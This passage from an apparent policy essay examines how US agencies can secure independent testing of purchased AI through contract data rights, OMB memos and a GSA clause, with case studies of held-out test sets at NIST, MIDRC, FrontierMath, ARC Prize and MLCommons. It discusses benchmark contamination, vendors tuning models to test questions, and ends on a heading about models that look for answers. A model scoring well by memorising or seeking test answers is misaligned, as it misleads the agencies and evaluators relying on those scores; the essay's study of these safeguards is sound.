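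The government's strongest rights are in the vendor's test results. It gets unlimited rights in "studies, analyses, test data, or similar data" produced under the contract if the contract specified the test as part of the work, even if the vendor developed the model privately. Tests the vendor chose to run before the contract don't qualify, so the agency should list the tests it wants as contract work and require the vendor to deliver the results.

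The data-rights rules protect the held-out test set least, because they mainly limit what the government may do with a vendor's material. One clause limits what a contractor may do with material from the government, but it covers files marked with another contractor's restrictions, and a test written by government staff would not have those markings. The secrecy rule in the Department of Defense manual on AI testing applies to military organizations, not vendors. If a vendor receives test items in a bug report, these rules alone may not stop it from training on them.

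Contract terms other than data-rights clauses may protect test data. Evans and Conroy say the Department of Defense often forbids contractors to disclose information about a contract. A ban on disclosure does not stop a vendor from privately training its own model on the test data, so the agency also needs to ban internal use.

When an agency pays another company to write the test, that company may still be able to sell the items to AI developers, because even unlimited rights are only a nonexclusive license. Under the deviation's rules for "special works", which cover material made for the government's own use, the agency can take over the copyright and restrict what else the company does with the items. It has to negotiate these terms because there is no standard clause.

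### How an inspection can become a delivery

Evans and Conroy warn contractors that broad audit rights can give the government a copy of a dataset that the contract doesn't list as a deliverable. Suppose a contract lets inspectors examine anything relevant to quality or security vulnerabilities. An inspector asks for a sample of the training data, and an engineer emails it. If the sample is technical data, the vendor has "otherwise provided" it under the contract. If the engineer also forgot to mark it, the government may presume that it has unlimited rights.

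The vendor has six months to ask to add a missing marking and must show that the omission was accidental. The contracting officer should normally agree only if the data have not been disclosed outside the government without restrictions.

An official who inspects files on the vendor's screen and leaves with only notes may have learned what the evaluator needed to know, but has no file to test later. It is also debatable whether the vendor has "provided" the file. The Department of Defense's *Understanding and Leveraging Data Rights in DoD Acquisitions*, an older guide for program staff, warns that "mere access may not protect the Government's interests". An audit clause meant for evaluation should specify whether inspectors may copy files and who else may examine them.

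### Commercial products

If the software is commercial, the vendor's ordinary license normally replaces these defaults. Under the Department of Defense deviation, officials are to buy commercial software under the license offered to the public, unless that license conflicts with federal procurement law or does not meet users' needs. No standard clause sets the government's rights. Officials may not require a vendor to give up additional rights or, with one exception, to supply technical information that it does not normally give customers, but they can negotiate for both.

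An agency can still bargain for the access that independent testing requires, and can reasonably argue that its users need a model that outsiders have tested. But the vendor can refuse, and the agency must then accept the ordinary license or look for another vendor.

The exception covers information about specific modifications that the government paid for. If an agency pays a vendor to fine-tune a commercial model on military documents, it can require records of that fine-tuning but not of the original training. The model will usually still count as commercial, because the rules allow minor modifications, including any type that vendors customarily offer.

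Whether weights count as software or technical data matters more when the product is commercial. The vendor's license governs commercial software, but the clause for commercial technical data still gives the government broad rights in OMIT data. An agency could argue that weights are technical data needed to operate the product. The vendor would answer that they are software and would probably win, but both sides have reason to avoid litigating the question.

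### Other transaction agreements

The Department of Defense can also buy research, prototypes and some follow-on production through other transaction agreements, which fall outside the ordinary procurement rules. The standard data-rights clauses apply only if the parties write them in, so the agency and the vendor can agree on their own terms for weights, test access and secrecy. But if the agreement doesn't cover these, the government has no standard license to fall back on, even for work it paid for entirely. Boeing's 2018 software case, which the government lost, arose under a related kind of agreement.

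A prototype agreement can lead to a production contract without another competition. If an agency leaves evaluation terms until the production contract, it will be negotiating them with the only supplier of a system it has already decided to buy.

### Two contracts that say nothing about evaluation

Suppose a company trains a targeting classifier, which identifies vehicles in aerial images, entirely with government money and on government imagery. The contract requires delivery of the working classifier and includes the standard noncommercial clause, but has no terms on testing, audits or ordering data later. A second agency subscribes, on the vendor's ordinary terms, to a commercial language model that runs on the vendor's servers.

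| Item | Classifier: what the evaluator could demand | Language model: what the evaluator could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any copy the government received, with unlimited rights, but not a separate weights file if the vendor delivered a sealed program | Nothing |
| Training code | Nothing, though the government has unlimited rights if it ever gets a copy | Nothing |
| Training data | The government's own imagery, but not the vendor's labels or a list of the images used | Nothing |
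| Vendor's test results | Any results the government received, but no others | Whatever the vendor gives its customers |
| Held-out set | New or withheld imagery, tested on the government's own computers | New questions, sent to the vendor's servers within the limits of the subscription |

The classifier's evaluator has a broad license but may lack the files that would show contamination. If the agency gave the vendor its whole image archive, the agency must collect new images that the vendor has not seen. If it kept some back, it can test the classifier soundly without the vendor's help, because it can run its copy of the program on a computer that the vendor cannot reach.

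Two changes to the facts would weaken the government's position. If the vendor had started from a model that someone else had already trained on ordinary photographs, as many developers do, the government would not have paid for that model and might get only the original developer's commercial license to it. And if the agency had used an other transaction agreement that did not mention data rights, it could not rely on the unlimited license in the standard clause, even though it had paid for all the training.

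The evaluator of the language model has roughly the same rights as any other customer. It can ask new questions and score the answers, but it cannot hash the weights or check the training data. The subscription terms determine whether the vendor may keep the questions and train on them. If the agency bought the subscription through a General Services Administration schedule, a catalog of prenegotiated federal contracts, even the defense rules on commercial software would not apply, and the agency's rights would depend on the schedule's terms.

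## What current policies and contract clauses say about independent testing

Neither the classifier's contract nor the chatbot's subscription had any terms on evaluation. Federal agencies have instructions not to buy AI without such terms, from the Department of Defense for military systems and from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, for most other purchases. Since October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies can buy from, has also had a standard clause for language models. The defense and OMB instructions bind officials, so a vendor has to follow them only where its contract repeats them.

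### The military's testing manual

DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on December 9, 2024, divides data into four sets and assigns responsibility for them. The organizations that test a system under realistic conditions "must withhold and reserve" the test data for their own use. A "trusted agent" helps them build and maintain the data and ensure that the tests include material the vendor did not use for training.

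The program manager, the official in charge of getting the system built, sets up the trusted agent with the testers. The Department of Defense does not require the agent to be independent of the vendor or the program office. This is a weakness because a manager whose project is late has reasons to want the system to pass, and a support company acting as the agent might also work for the vendor. A contract can address this by naming the agent and barring it from other work for the vendor.

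The testers also need the vendor's training data to check that none of the held-out items appear there, because the vendor couldn't do this check without seeing the test. Under the manual, the program manager must make sure that the testers get the training data, the records describing the data, and the model's technical specifications, and must also secure the "associated data rights". Test plans must explain how the test data differ from the training data, for instance in where they came from, and say whether the vendor will keep training the model during the test.

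The manual's paragraph on contracts is unusually specific about access. It covers the vendor's computing environment and version control system, the training and validation data, the model's design and weights, and the training settings. The testers should get enough detail to check the vendor's performance results. An evaluator with this access could hash the weights and search the training data for test items.

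However, the test organizations only have to "work with the program manager to inform" contracts on these subjects. The manual has no model clause, and a contract can omit every item on the list without violating this paragraph of the manual. A program manager can therefore be required to give testers training data that the contract provides no way to obtain.

The department plans to extend the manual to generative AI and reinforcement learning, which it currently excludes, once methods for testing them mature. An agency should therefore check for a newer version before it drafts a contract. The Department of Defense's February 2025 guidebook on testing during development also leaves generative AI and a fuller treatment of reinforcement learning to later releases. The guidebook is advisory and includes a section on contracting. It also warns that developers change AI systems so quickly that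 results from one test may not support a later decision.

### OMB's three memos

OMB has addressed test data in three memos since 2024. Its instructions have become stricter about keeping that data secret, but they require less disclosure from vendors.

OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as M-24-10, contained a warning under the heading "Overfitting to Known Test Data". Overfitting means learning the particular examples instead of the general skill. If a vendor might have access to the test data, perhaps because the agency had released it, the agency was to ensure "as appropriate" that the vendor was not "directly relying" on it for training. The memo did not explain how an agency could check this. The word "directly" could also allow a vendor to train on paraphrases of the test data, or to keep whichever version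 of its model scores best on it.

Six months later, OMB's *M-24-18* (2024) required agencies to evaluate AI that affects people's rights or safety with data they had defined themselves. "To the extent practicable," the vendor should not have access to that data. Agencies also had to consider requiring vendors to report any overlap between the test data and the training data, which is close to asking them outright about contamination. OMB also suggested requesting training logs detailed enough for someone to reproduce or verify a training run.

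OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, replaced that memo in April 2025. It covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and older contracts if the agency exercises an option to extend them after that date.

| | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-24-18 (September 2024) | M-25-22 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered by the test-data rule | AI that agencies buy | AI that affects rights or safety | Most AI that agencies buy |
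| Test data | Vendors should not train directly on test data they can see | Agency's own data, kept from the vendor "to the extent practicable" | Agency's own data, kept from the vendor |
| Information about training data | Agencies should learn where the data came from | Agencies must consider requiring their source and any overlap with test data | Agencies should seek documentation "where appropriate" |
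| Vendor's duty to allow testing | No specific rule | Contracts must provide enough access and time | Vendors must provide the access and time needed |

M-25-22 requires an agency to test with data it has defined, but only strongly recommends keeping those data secret from the vendor, because that sentence uses "should". The memo dropped the words "to the extent practicable", so an agency has less justification for sharing the data.

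Agencies will find that recommendation hard to follow when a model runs only on the vendor's servers. OMB's best suggestion, in the part of the memo about choosing a vendor, is that agencies consider building a test environment on their own networks. If the vendor will not install its model there, the agency has to rely on the vendor's promise not to keep or use the test questions.

OMB also lets an agency leave testing to the vendor when that is "most appropriate", provided the agency monitors the testing closely and gets results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable. A vendor that runs the test has the test items, so an agency should not use this option with a held-out set it hopes to reuse.

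The main text of M-25-22 has no equivalent of the 2024 language on overlap or training logs. The memo does not prohibit agencies from copying that language into their contracts, and I think they should.

The EU AI Act defines testing data as data for an independent evaluation of a system before it goes on the market. The vendor normally chooses and holds this data, so it is independent of the training data but not of the vendor. The EU's model clauses for public buyers of AI build on the Act, so a European buyer that wants to test with questions the vendor has never seen should explicitly require this in the contract.

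### The GSA clause from March to October 2026

An OMB memo leaves each agency to write its own contract terms. On March 6, 2026, GSA published the first draft of a single clause, 552.239-7001, for everyone who buys through its contracts.

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gave the government the right to run automated tests "at any time using its own benchmarks". The tests could cover bias, truthfulness, safety or anything else the government chose, and the vendor had to provide the interfaces for running them. All benchmarks, test data and methods counted as "Government Data", which the government had no duty to disclose.

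This provision was very good for independent testing because it let the government test the system its staff actually used, so a vendor could not pass by submitting a special copy. Classifying the test as Government Data also brought it under the draft's handling rules. Vendor employees could look at such data only when strictly necessary, and their access had to be recorded in a log the government could see. The vendor had to delete the data when the contract ended and certify the deletion.

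Industry objected strongly to other parts of the draft, including a ban on foreign AI components and a license to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose". GSA published a revision on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026), written for the law firm Jenner & Block, compares the two drafts. The revision covered only large language models, but it applied to all GSA contracts instead of just the schedules. The government could still run unannounced tests and keep the benchmarks and methods secret, but it had to disclose them if it cited biased AI as the reason for an adverse action against the vendor.

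Under that exception, an agency that acted on a failed bias test would have to give the test to the vendor. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government could terminate a contract for cause. The agency would therefore have to wait while the vendor repaired the model, then decide whether the repair had worked. It could not rely on the same questions, because the vendor could have trained on them during the wait. It would need a second secret set, preferably written before it sent the notice.

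As Pullin and colleagues describe it, the exception applied only to biased AI. The clause would not have required an agency to reveal a test of, for example, how accurately an AI summarizes medical records. A vendor that challenged a termination in court might still obtain the test as evidence.

The June draft gave evaluators less access to the vendor's material than the March draft did. Crowell & Moring notes that the June draft exempted trade secrets from the vendor's duty to provide documentation. Vendors will almost always consider their weights and training records trade secrets. The March draft would not have given evaluators much more, though, since it asked for "existing commercial documentation", which is unlikely to include a copy of the weights.

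Both drafts made an exception for custom work by giving the government ownership of "custom developments", and the March definition included models fine-tuned for the government. But the vendor kept the base model, and because most of a fine-tuned model's capabilities come from its base model, the two sides could easily have disagreed about what an evaluator was allowed to inspect.

*GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that GSA issued the final text of its AI clause around October 1, to take effect on October 19, with some changes that industry had asked for. The clause is a class deviation, like the defense data-rights rules, and a formal rulemaking will follow. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause covers chatbots, agents and similar products if a language model is a material feature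 and government data pass through it. GSA planned to add the clause to schedule contracts on November 6. Once a schedule contract includes it, a buyer of the chatbot in the earlier example no longer depends entirely on the vendor's subscription terms.

The June draft had separate flowdown clauses for four kinds of company, from the model's developer to the firm that operates it. The final text has a single flowdown clause for subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model handling Government Data. The vendor must use its best efforts to check on these subcontractors and must report a material violation within 72 hours. A company that only labels data might argue that the clause doesn't cover it, so an agency that lets such a company see test questions should name it in the contract.

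GSA also defined "fully open" models, whose developers publish the weights, the code and the training, validation and testing data. An evaluator can search the training data without the vendor's help. An "open-weight" model is released without that data, so an evaluator can hash the weights file and run the model privately but cannot check what data it was trained on.

GSA substantially changed its text between June and October, so the June wording on benchmarks is not a safe basis for planning a test. A contracting officer should check the October text (memo RGO-2026-01) for the right to test, the secrecy of the benchmarks and the trade-secret exemption. If any of these terms are missing or weaker than the agency needs, the officer should negotiate them separately.

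Some purchases fall outside all of these rules. A language model built into a weapons system is generative AI, so the defense manual does not apply. M-25-22 does not cover components of national security systems. The GSA clause applies only if the program buys through GSA. When none of the rules apply, the program office has to write all its evaluation terms itself.

### Whether the training ban protects test questions

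The March draft counted prompts as Government Data, which would include test questions sent to a chatbot. The June definition also included everything the government submitted to the model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Both drafts prohibited vendors from training on Government Data, so an agency that sent test questions to the vendor's servers under either version would have had a clear promise that the vendor would not train on them.

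M-25-22 requires a narrower ban in every contract it covers. Vendors may not use nonpublic agency inputs, or the model's answers, to train "publicly or commercially available" AI without the agency's explicit consent.

These bans are less useful before the agency has chosen a vendor. Under M-25-22, agencies must test the systems on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before they make an award. Bidders have no contract at that stage, and losing bidders never will, so the bans would not bind them. An agency needs a short test agreement with each bidder before it sends the first test question.

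Whether the contract covers test questions can also depend on which account the evaluator uses. In the March draft, data inputs included anything submitted "by or on behalf of the Government". Questions an evaluator submitted through the agency's account would clearly have qualified. But an evaluator who signed up for a personal subscription would have accepted the vendor's ordinary terms, and the agency might have had to argue that its own contract still covered the questions.

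Repairs are the most serious gap. Suppose an agency sends the vendor 40 questions that the chatbot failed and asks for a fix. The vendor fine-tunes the government's copy of the model on those questions. The copy now answers them correctly, but the test is contaminated for the model the agency will test next.

Under the March draft, the vendor would have had a decent defense. The draft allowed it to use Government Data to perform the contract and provide technical support, and the paragraph on feedback barred improvements based on Government Data "except solely in the performance of this contract". The agency could reply that the ban on training had no such exception. OMB's ban would not settle the argument, because it covers only publicly or commercially available models, and a model reserved for the government is neither.

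The drafters were probably thinking of a vendor that uses an agency's documents to improve a product for other customers. It makes sense to let the vendor use ordinary documents to improve the government's own copy. Test items need a stricter rule that bars anyone from using them to change any model, including the one the government is buying.

An agency will also find it hard to discover a violation. The 72-hour reporting rule in the final clause depends on the vendor noticing that test questions have entered a training set and admitting it. The access logs in the March draft would have helped detect employees who opened the files, but not an automated process that collects prompts for training, which could run without anyone reading them.

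### Usage records

A vendor can learn about a test without keeping any of the questions. Suppose its records show 500 requests from one agency between 2:00 and 2:20 a.m., all about the same length and sent by a program. An engineer could reasonably guess that this was a test. Token counts, which measure text in the small pieces a model processes, would show roughly how long the questions and answers were. The vendor could use the pattern to recognize the next test and answer it with a better model.

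The March draft did not make clear whether the vendor could keep such records for its own purposes. It excluded technical data such as token counts and processing times from Government Data, provided they contained no "government usage context", a phrase it did not define. A vendor could have argued that a list of times and token counts had no such context, and the agency could have replied that the list showed when and how it tests its systems.

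The final text defines government usage context as a record, or several records taken together, that exists because the government used the model and that shows how the government works. According to Wiley, records qualify if they reasonably support a "material inference" about nonpublic activities, workloads, priorities or methods. Covering records "in the aggregate" is a good approach because 500 token counts with times attached reveal a testing method, even though a single count reveals almost nothing.

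The agency and the vendor can still disagree about when an inference is material. GSA also added "technical system-level generated information" to the exclusions from data outputs, and vendors will want to classify as many of their logs as possible that way. They need some of these records for billing and security anyway. An agency can make its tests harder to recognize by spreading the questions over several days and mixing them with ordinary traffic.

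### Vendors' objections to undisclosed tests

Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies still had major objections after the June revision. One concerned the "unbiased AI principles", which require a model to be truthful and not favor ideological dogma. The March draft had asked vendors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. The June draft required them to "ensure" compliance, and a vendor that lost its contract for failing to do so could owe part of the cost of shutting the system down. GSA had to cap that cost at a percentage of the contract's value.

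A vendor in that position can fairly object that it cannot predict the result of a test it has never seen. "Truthful" is a broad standard for which two careful evaluators could write quite different tests. Chance also affects the result of even a well-defined test. If a contract requires 85% on a 500-question test, a model whose true accuracy is 86% will fall short about one time in four. If the government runs a fresh test every quarter, the vendor has about a two-in-three chance of failing at least once during the year, even though its product meets the requirement.

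Secret tests can contain mistakes, just as public ones can. OpenAI was able to find faulty grading in SWE-bench Verified because the tasks were public. A vendor that fails a secret test has a strong reason to look for wrong answers in the answer key but can't see it.

A vendor can contaminate a disclosed test by training on it. This harms the agency and also honest competitors, who lose sales to a company whose model scored well by memorizing the test.

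I think the reply is right about the questions and the vendors are right about most of the rest. An agency can publish the subjects, format, scoring rules, pass mark and some sample questions while keeping the test items secret, as people who set professional exams do. It can act only on a shortfall larger than chance would explain. An outside expert can check disputed items without showing them to the vendor. A vendor that knows the subjects will prepare for them, but that is mostly harmless if the subjects match the work.

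*'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved by the final text but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

### Licenses that restrict testing

Commercial software licenses sometimes forbid customers from benchmarking a product or publishing the results without the seller's permission. A federal agency that accepts such a license unchanged will have trouble following M-25-22, under which vendors must provide the access and time needed for independent evaluation. Defense officials normally accept the vendor's public license for commercial software, so they should check it for a testing ban before they sign.

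According to Wiley, the GSA clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button. If the contract gives the government a right to run its own benchmarks, that right overrides a license's ban on testing. But if the contract only prohibits training on government data, there is no conflict, and the vendor can still enforce the ban. An agency therefore needs a written right to test, even if the vendor has promised not to train on its data.

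Agencies also have less protection for discussing test results than they did in 2024. Under M-24-18, contracts could not stop an agency from disclosing how it tested a system and what it found. M-25-22 protects only "internally disclosing" how the vendor tests and what the results are. An agency that wants to show its findings to an outside evaluator, or warn another agency about a product that failed, should get permission in the contract.

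## Organizations that keep test data from developers, and what happened

An agency with the right to test a model still needs someone to collect the test items, keep them secret and run the test. Several organizations already do this, in fields including face recognition and research mathematics. In some tests the developer sends its software to the evaluator, while in others the evaluator sends questions to the developer's servers, where they are much harder to protect.

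### NIST and face recognition

NIST has tested face recognition software for more than twenty years. *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports that in 2018 NIST ran 203 algorithms from 51 companies and one university on over 30 million photographs. The main set held 26.6 million mugshots of 12.3 million people. NIST calls such photographs "sequestered", meaning developers cannot use them for training or testing. A smaller set of 2.5 million pictures was less secure because it came from the internet. Developers may already have had some of these pictures, but they did not know which ones NIST had chosen.

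A developer sends NIST an encrypted copy of its compiled software, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. NIST confirms on a few sample images that the software gives the same results as on the developer's machines, then runs the full test on its own computers. The software may not learn from the test images or contact a server. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, warn that if the software tries to make a connection, NIST will stop all of that developer's tests and delete its reports.

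NIST publishes the software's error rates and speed under the developer's name. NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) lets a developer withdraw only before NIST receives its software, so the developer cannot see its score before deciding whether to take part. In return, NIST promises to protect the software as confidential business information and use it only for the agreed test.

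Developers can normally submit one algorithm every four months. Grother and colleagues say this limit is partly meant to slow tuning to the test data. Some NIST tests give developers more help. NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024) describes a video test in which developers received report cards after the first phase and could then submit up to two more algorithms.

In late 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused IntelliVision of claiming without evidence that its face recognition software was among the most accurate on the market. Faegre Drinker's *FTC sends a reminder to facial recognition tech companies* reports that the agency pointed to NIST's published results, in which the company's algorithm was not in the top 100. The FTC also alleged that IntelliVision had trained its software on images of about 100,000 people, although it advertised millions.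 NIST's test could not have revealed this, because developers do not tell NIST what data they trained on.

NIST cannot completely rule out contamination, because some US police forces publish mugshots and a developer could have trained on a few of the test photographs without getting anything from NIST. A more practical problem for buyers is that NIST accepts prototypes the developer does not sell. A high score is therefore weak evidence about the product on sale unless the buyer can confirm that it is the same software.

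NIST's photographs also contained mistakes. Some did not show a face, and clerical errors had attached the wrong identity to others. In one test with a gallery of 12 million people, NEC's algorithm left the right person out of its top 50 candidates in 0.25% of searches. After NIST removed the faulty pictures, along with side views that did not belong in the test, the figure fell to 0.08%, which means faults in the test had caused about two-thirds of the algorithm's apparent failures.

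Researchers also criticized NIST for using photographs of people who had not consented. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* reports that one dataset, supplied by the FBI, included mugshots taken before trial. NIST replied that its use of other agencies' data had followed the rules for protecting human subjects. An agency that plans to build a held-out set from its own case files could face the same objection, and should check that it has legal authority to use the files this way.

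In July 2026 NIST began offering similar testing for other kinds of AI through its AI Technology Evaluation program (NIST 2026). An organization can supply a dataset that nobody else has, and NIST will run submitted models on it. An agency could use this to test models on its own work without building a laboratory. In its *FAQs*, NIST promises to protect both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not secret.

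NIST's program started with one example model and three tests, covering quantum devices (641 items), human genetics (10,000 items) and public safety images. It is too early to judge how well the program will work. NIST will need developers' cooperation to test models with unpublished weights.

### Medical images

The Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC), led by US radiology and medical physics societies, collects scans for training and testing medical AI. According to its slides, MIDRC releases about 80% of the scans and withholds about 20% as test data. A program assigns patients to the two sets, balancing them by race, age, sex, ethnicity, COVID-19 status and type of scan.

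When a developer brings a finished algorithm with a specific medical use, MIDRC draws a sample of withheld scans matched to that use and the intended patients. The developer learns how the algorithm performed but does not receive the scans. If the developer returns with new versions, the samples may overlap, and the scores may gradually reveal information about the withheld scans.

Because the balancing makes the withheld patients closely resemble the public ones, a good score is decent evidence that the algorithm did not just memorize its training scans. It is weaker evidence that the algorithm would work at a hospital with older scanners or a different mix of patients. Hospitals also keep their original scans, so a vendor that bought data from one of them could have trained on some of the withheld scans without knowing it.

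Many medical device makers hold their own test data and have to keep them from their engineers. The consultancy Innolitics quotes Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance that a company wanting to reuse test data may need a "firewall" between those data and its algorithm developers. If the FDA isn't satisfied, the company may have to collect a new test set, which Innolitics says could cost $100,000 to $500,000.

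### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems written to test AI. Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, announced it in November 2024 and described the problems as new and unpublished. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. The same day, Epoch updated its paper on FrontierMath to thank OpenAI for its support.

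The FrontierMath paper did not explain what OpenAI had received in return for its support. In January 2025 an Epoch contractor published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the discussion site LessWrong. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or use shared online editors. Many of them did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work.

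Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologized in a reply to the post. He confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions, and said there was a "verbal agreement" that it would not train on them. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* that OpenAI had not answered when asked whether it had used this access in training o3. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, wrote publicly that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development at all.

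Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It also had the solutions, except for a set of 50 problems that Epoch was still finishing. OpenAI would receive only the questions for that set. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

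Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. The contract allowed Epoch to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but Epoch admitted that it had not done this consistently.

In December 2024 the public saw a score that OpenAI had measured itself, using problems that it owned and had the answers to. The held-out set meant to provide an independent check was not finished. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Epoch's later results differed from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that this may be because OpenAI gave its models more computing time or better supporting software, or used a different selection of problems.

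None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But even if OpenAI kept its promise, the contract weakened Epoch's independence because the company being tested controlled when the public learned of its role and who else could examine the questions. A government laboratory that wanted to check the answer key would have had to ask OpenAI. Epoch kept the important right to publish unfavorable results, but readers could not judge how much weight to give those results without knowing the contract's other terms.

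The promise about training was also too narrow. Commenters on the LessWrong post urged Epoch to get the promise in writing, and one of the mathematicians asked how anyone would check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others pointed out that OpenAI could keep the promise and still use the problems to choose between versions of a model, which also tunes the model to the test.

Epoch has since made more detailed comparisons possible. By the time it tested GPT-5.4 Pro, the private problems in the three easier tiers numbered 290. OpenAI had all the questions and the solutions to 237 of them. The hardest tier had 48 private problems, and OpenAI had the questions and solutions for 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives these results:

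| Problems | Score where OpenAI had the solutions | Score on held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. In Tier 4 the model did better on the held-out problems, the opposite of what contamination would produce. It did worse on them in the easier tiers, but with only 53 held-out problems, the gap would have to reach about 15 points to be unlikely to be due to chance. The held-out set is therefore large enough to expose gross cheating but could easily miss the modest score inflation that decides whether a product passes.

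Another weakness of those 53 problems is that OpenAI has the questions, and a strong enough model or a hired mathematician can work out the answers. Withholding the answer key alone protects a test only while the questions are too hard for the vendor to solve, so this protection will weaken as models improve.

Because the FrontierMath problems were secret, few people outside Epoch AI and OpenAI could check them for mistakes for a year and a half. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42% of the problems, fixing 135 and removing 12. OpenAI still has exclusive access to a subset of the 338 that remain.

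Epoch AI's *Funders* lists OpenAI as a client for a "FrontierMath Data Audit" in 2026. Paying to correct a faulty test is reasonable, but a company Epoch grades has again paid for work on the test. Epoch now commits to disclosing sponsorship and data access. It also received $22.7 million in general support from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026, which should make it easier to turn down a contract with bad terms.

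The hardest tier is now too easy for the best models. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, which works out to 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. OpenAI's access cannot explain this result, because the model must also have solved nearly all the held-out problems.

Epoch has helped create a test that needs no secret answers. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) selected 68 problems for *FrontierMath Erdős* that mathematicians had not yet solved. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. The answers can't leak because nobody has them, but few agencies could use this method, since most of their work has no equivalent of a proof checker.

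### ARC Prize and MLCommons

ARC Prize, a nonprofit, tests models on colored-grid puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. It owns the puzzles and keeps two hidden sets. Contestants in its public competition submit programs that run on the private set without an internet connection. Commercial models that run only on their developers' servers are tested on the other set, which is called "semi-private" because those companies receive the questions.

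ARC Prize tested o3 in December 2024, the same month that OpenAI announced the model's FrontierMath score, and handled the evaluation better. It ran the semi-private test itself and disclosed with the score that OpenAI had trained the model on the public practice puzzles. ARC Prize's 2024 technical report acknowledges that several competitions had reused the same 100 puzzles in the private set, so the many scores ARC Prize returned could have revealed something about those puzzles.

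A buyer also needs to know which set a score comes from. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the newest version of the test "saturated", according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. That claim is much stronger if the score comes from puzzles that OpenAI's engineers had never seen.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a test of whether chatbots respond safely to dangerous requests. It publishes practice prompts but keeps the official ones secret. It also withholds the AI model that grades the responses, because a developer with a copy could train its chatbot to give responses that the model grades highly. The consortium's members include AI companies, so an agency relying on its results should ask which of those companies' employees can see the official prompts.

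### Cost, and models that stay with the vendor

| Test | Where the model runs | Who pays | Could it test a model available only on the vendor's servers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST face recognition | NIST's computers | NIST, apart from the developer's cost of adapting its software | No |
| MIDRC | With the withheld scans | Mostly federal research funds | No, unless MIDRC sent scans to the vendor |
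| FrontierMath | Usually the vendor's servers | OpenAI paid for the original problems | Yes, but the vendor receives the questions |
| ARC Prize, private set | Competition computers with no internet | ARC Prize | No |
| ARC Prize, semi-private set | The vendor's servers | ARC Prize | Yes, but the vendor receives the questions |
| MLCommons | Usually the vendor's servers | The consortium | Yes, but the vendor receives the prompts |

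The organizations that best protect their test data require vendors to hand over their software. Face recognition companies accept this because NIST's results help them sell, and compiled software reveals little. A company whose main asset is a large language model has more to lose. If it refuses, the agency can send questions to the company's servers under the company's promise not to keep them, or look for a secure computing environment that both sides trust.

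Test questions can be expensive to write. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to create, a rough guess that was probably too high because it assumed about 1,000 problems. An agency's own staff could write questions about benefit claims or maintenance records for much less, but given the FrontierMath corrections, the agency should probably also budget for a second person to check every answer.

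Running the test costs money too. Adamczewski and Bloom allowed each model up to $300 per problem, or $20,400 for all 68. At MIDRC, the drawback is that researchers cannot train on the scans it withholds.

A vendor's offer to cover these costs will tempt an agency with a small budget. FrontierMath shows that, before accepting, the agency should find out who will own the test questions, who will see them and who may talk about the arrangement. An evaluator that depends on the vendor's money can still do honest work, but the vendor should not get the questions in exchange.

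### Models that look for the answers

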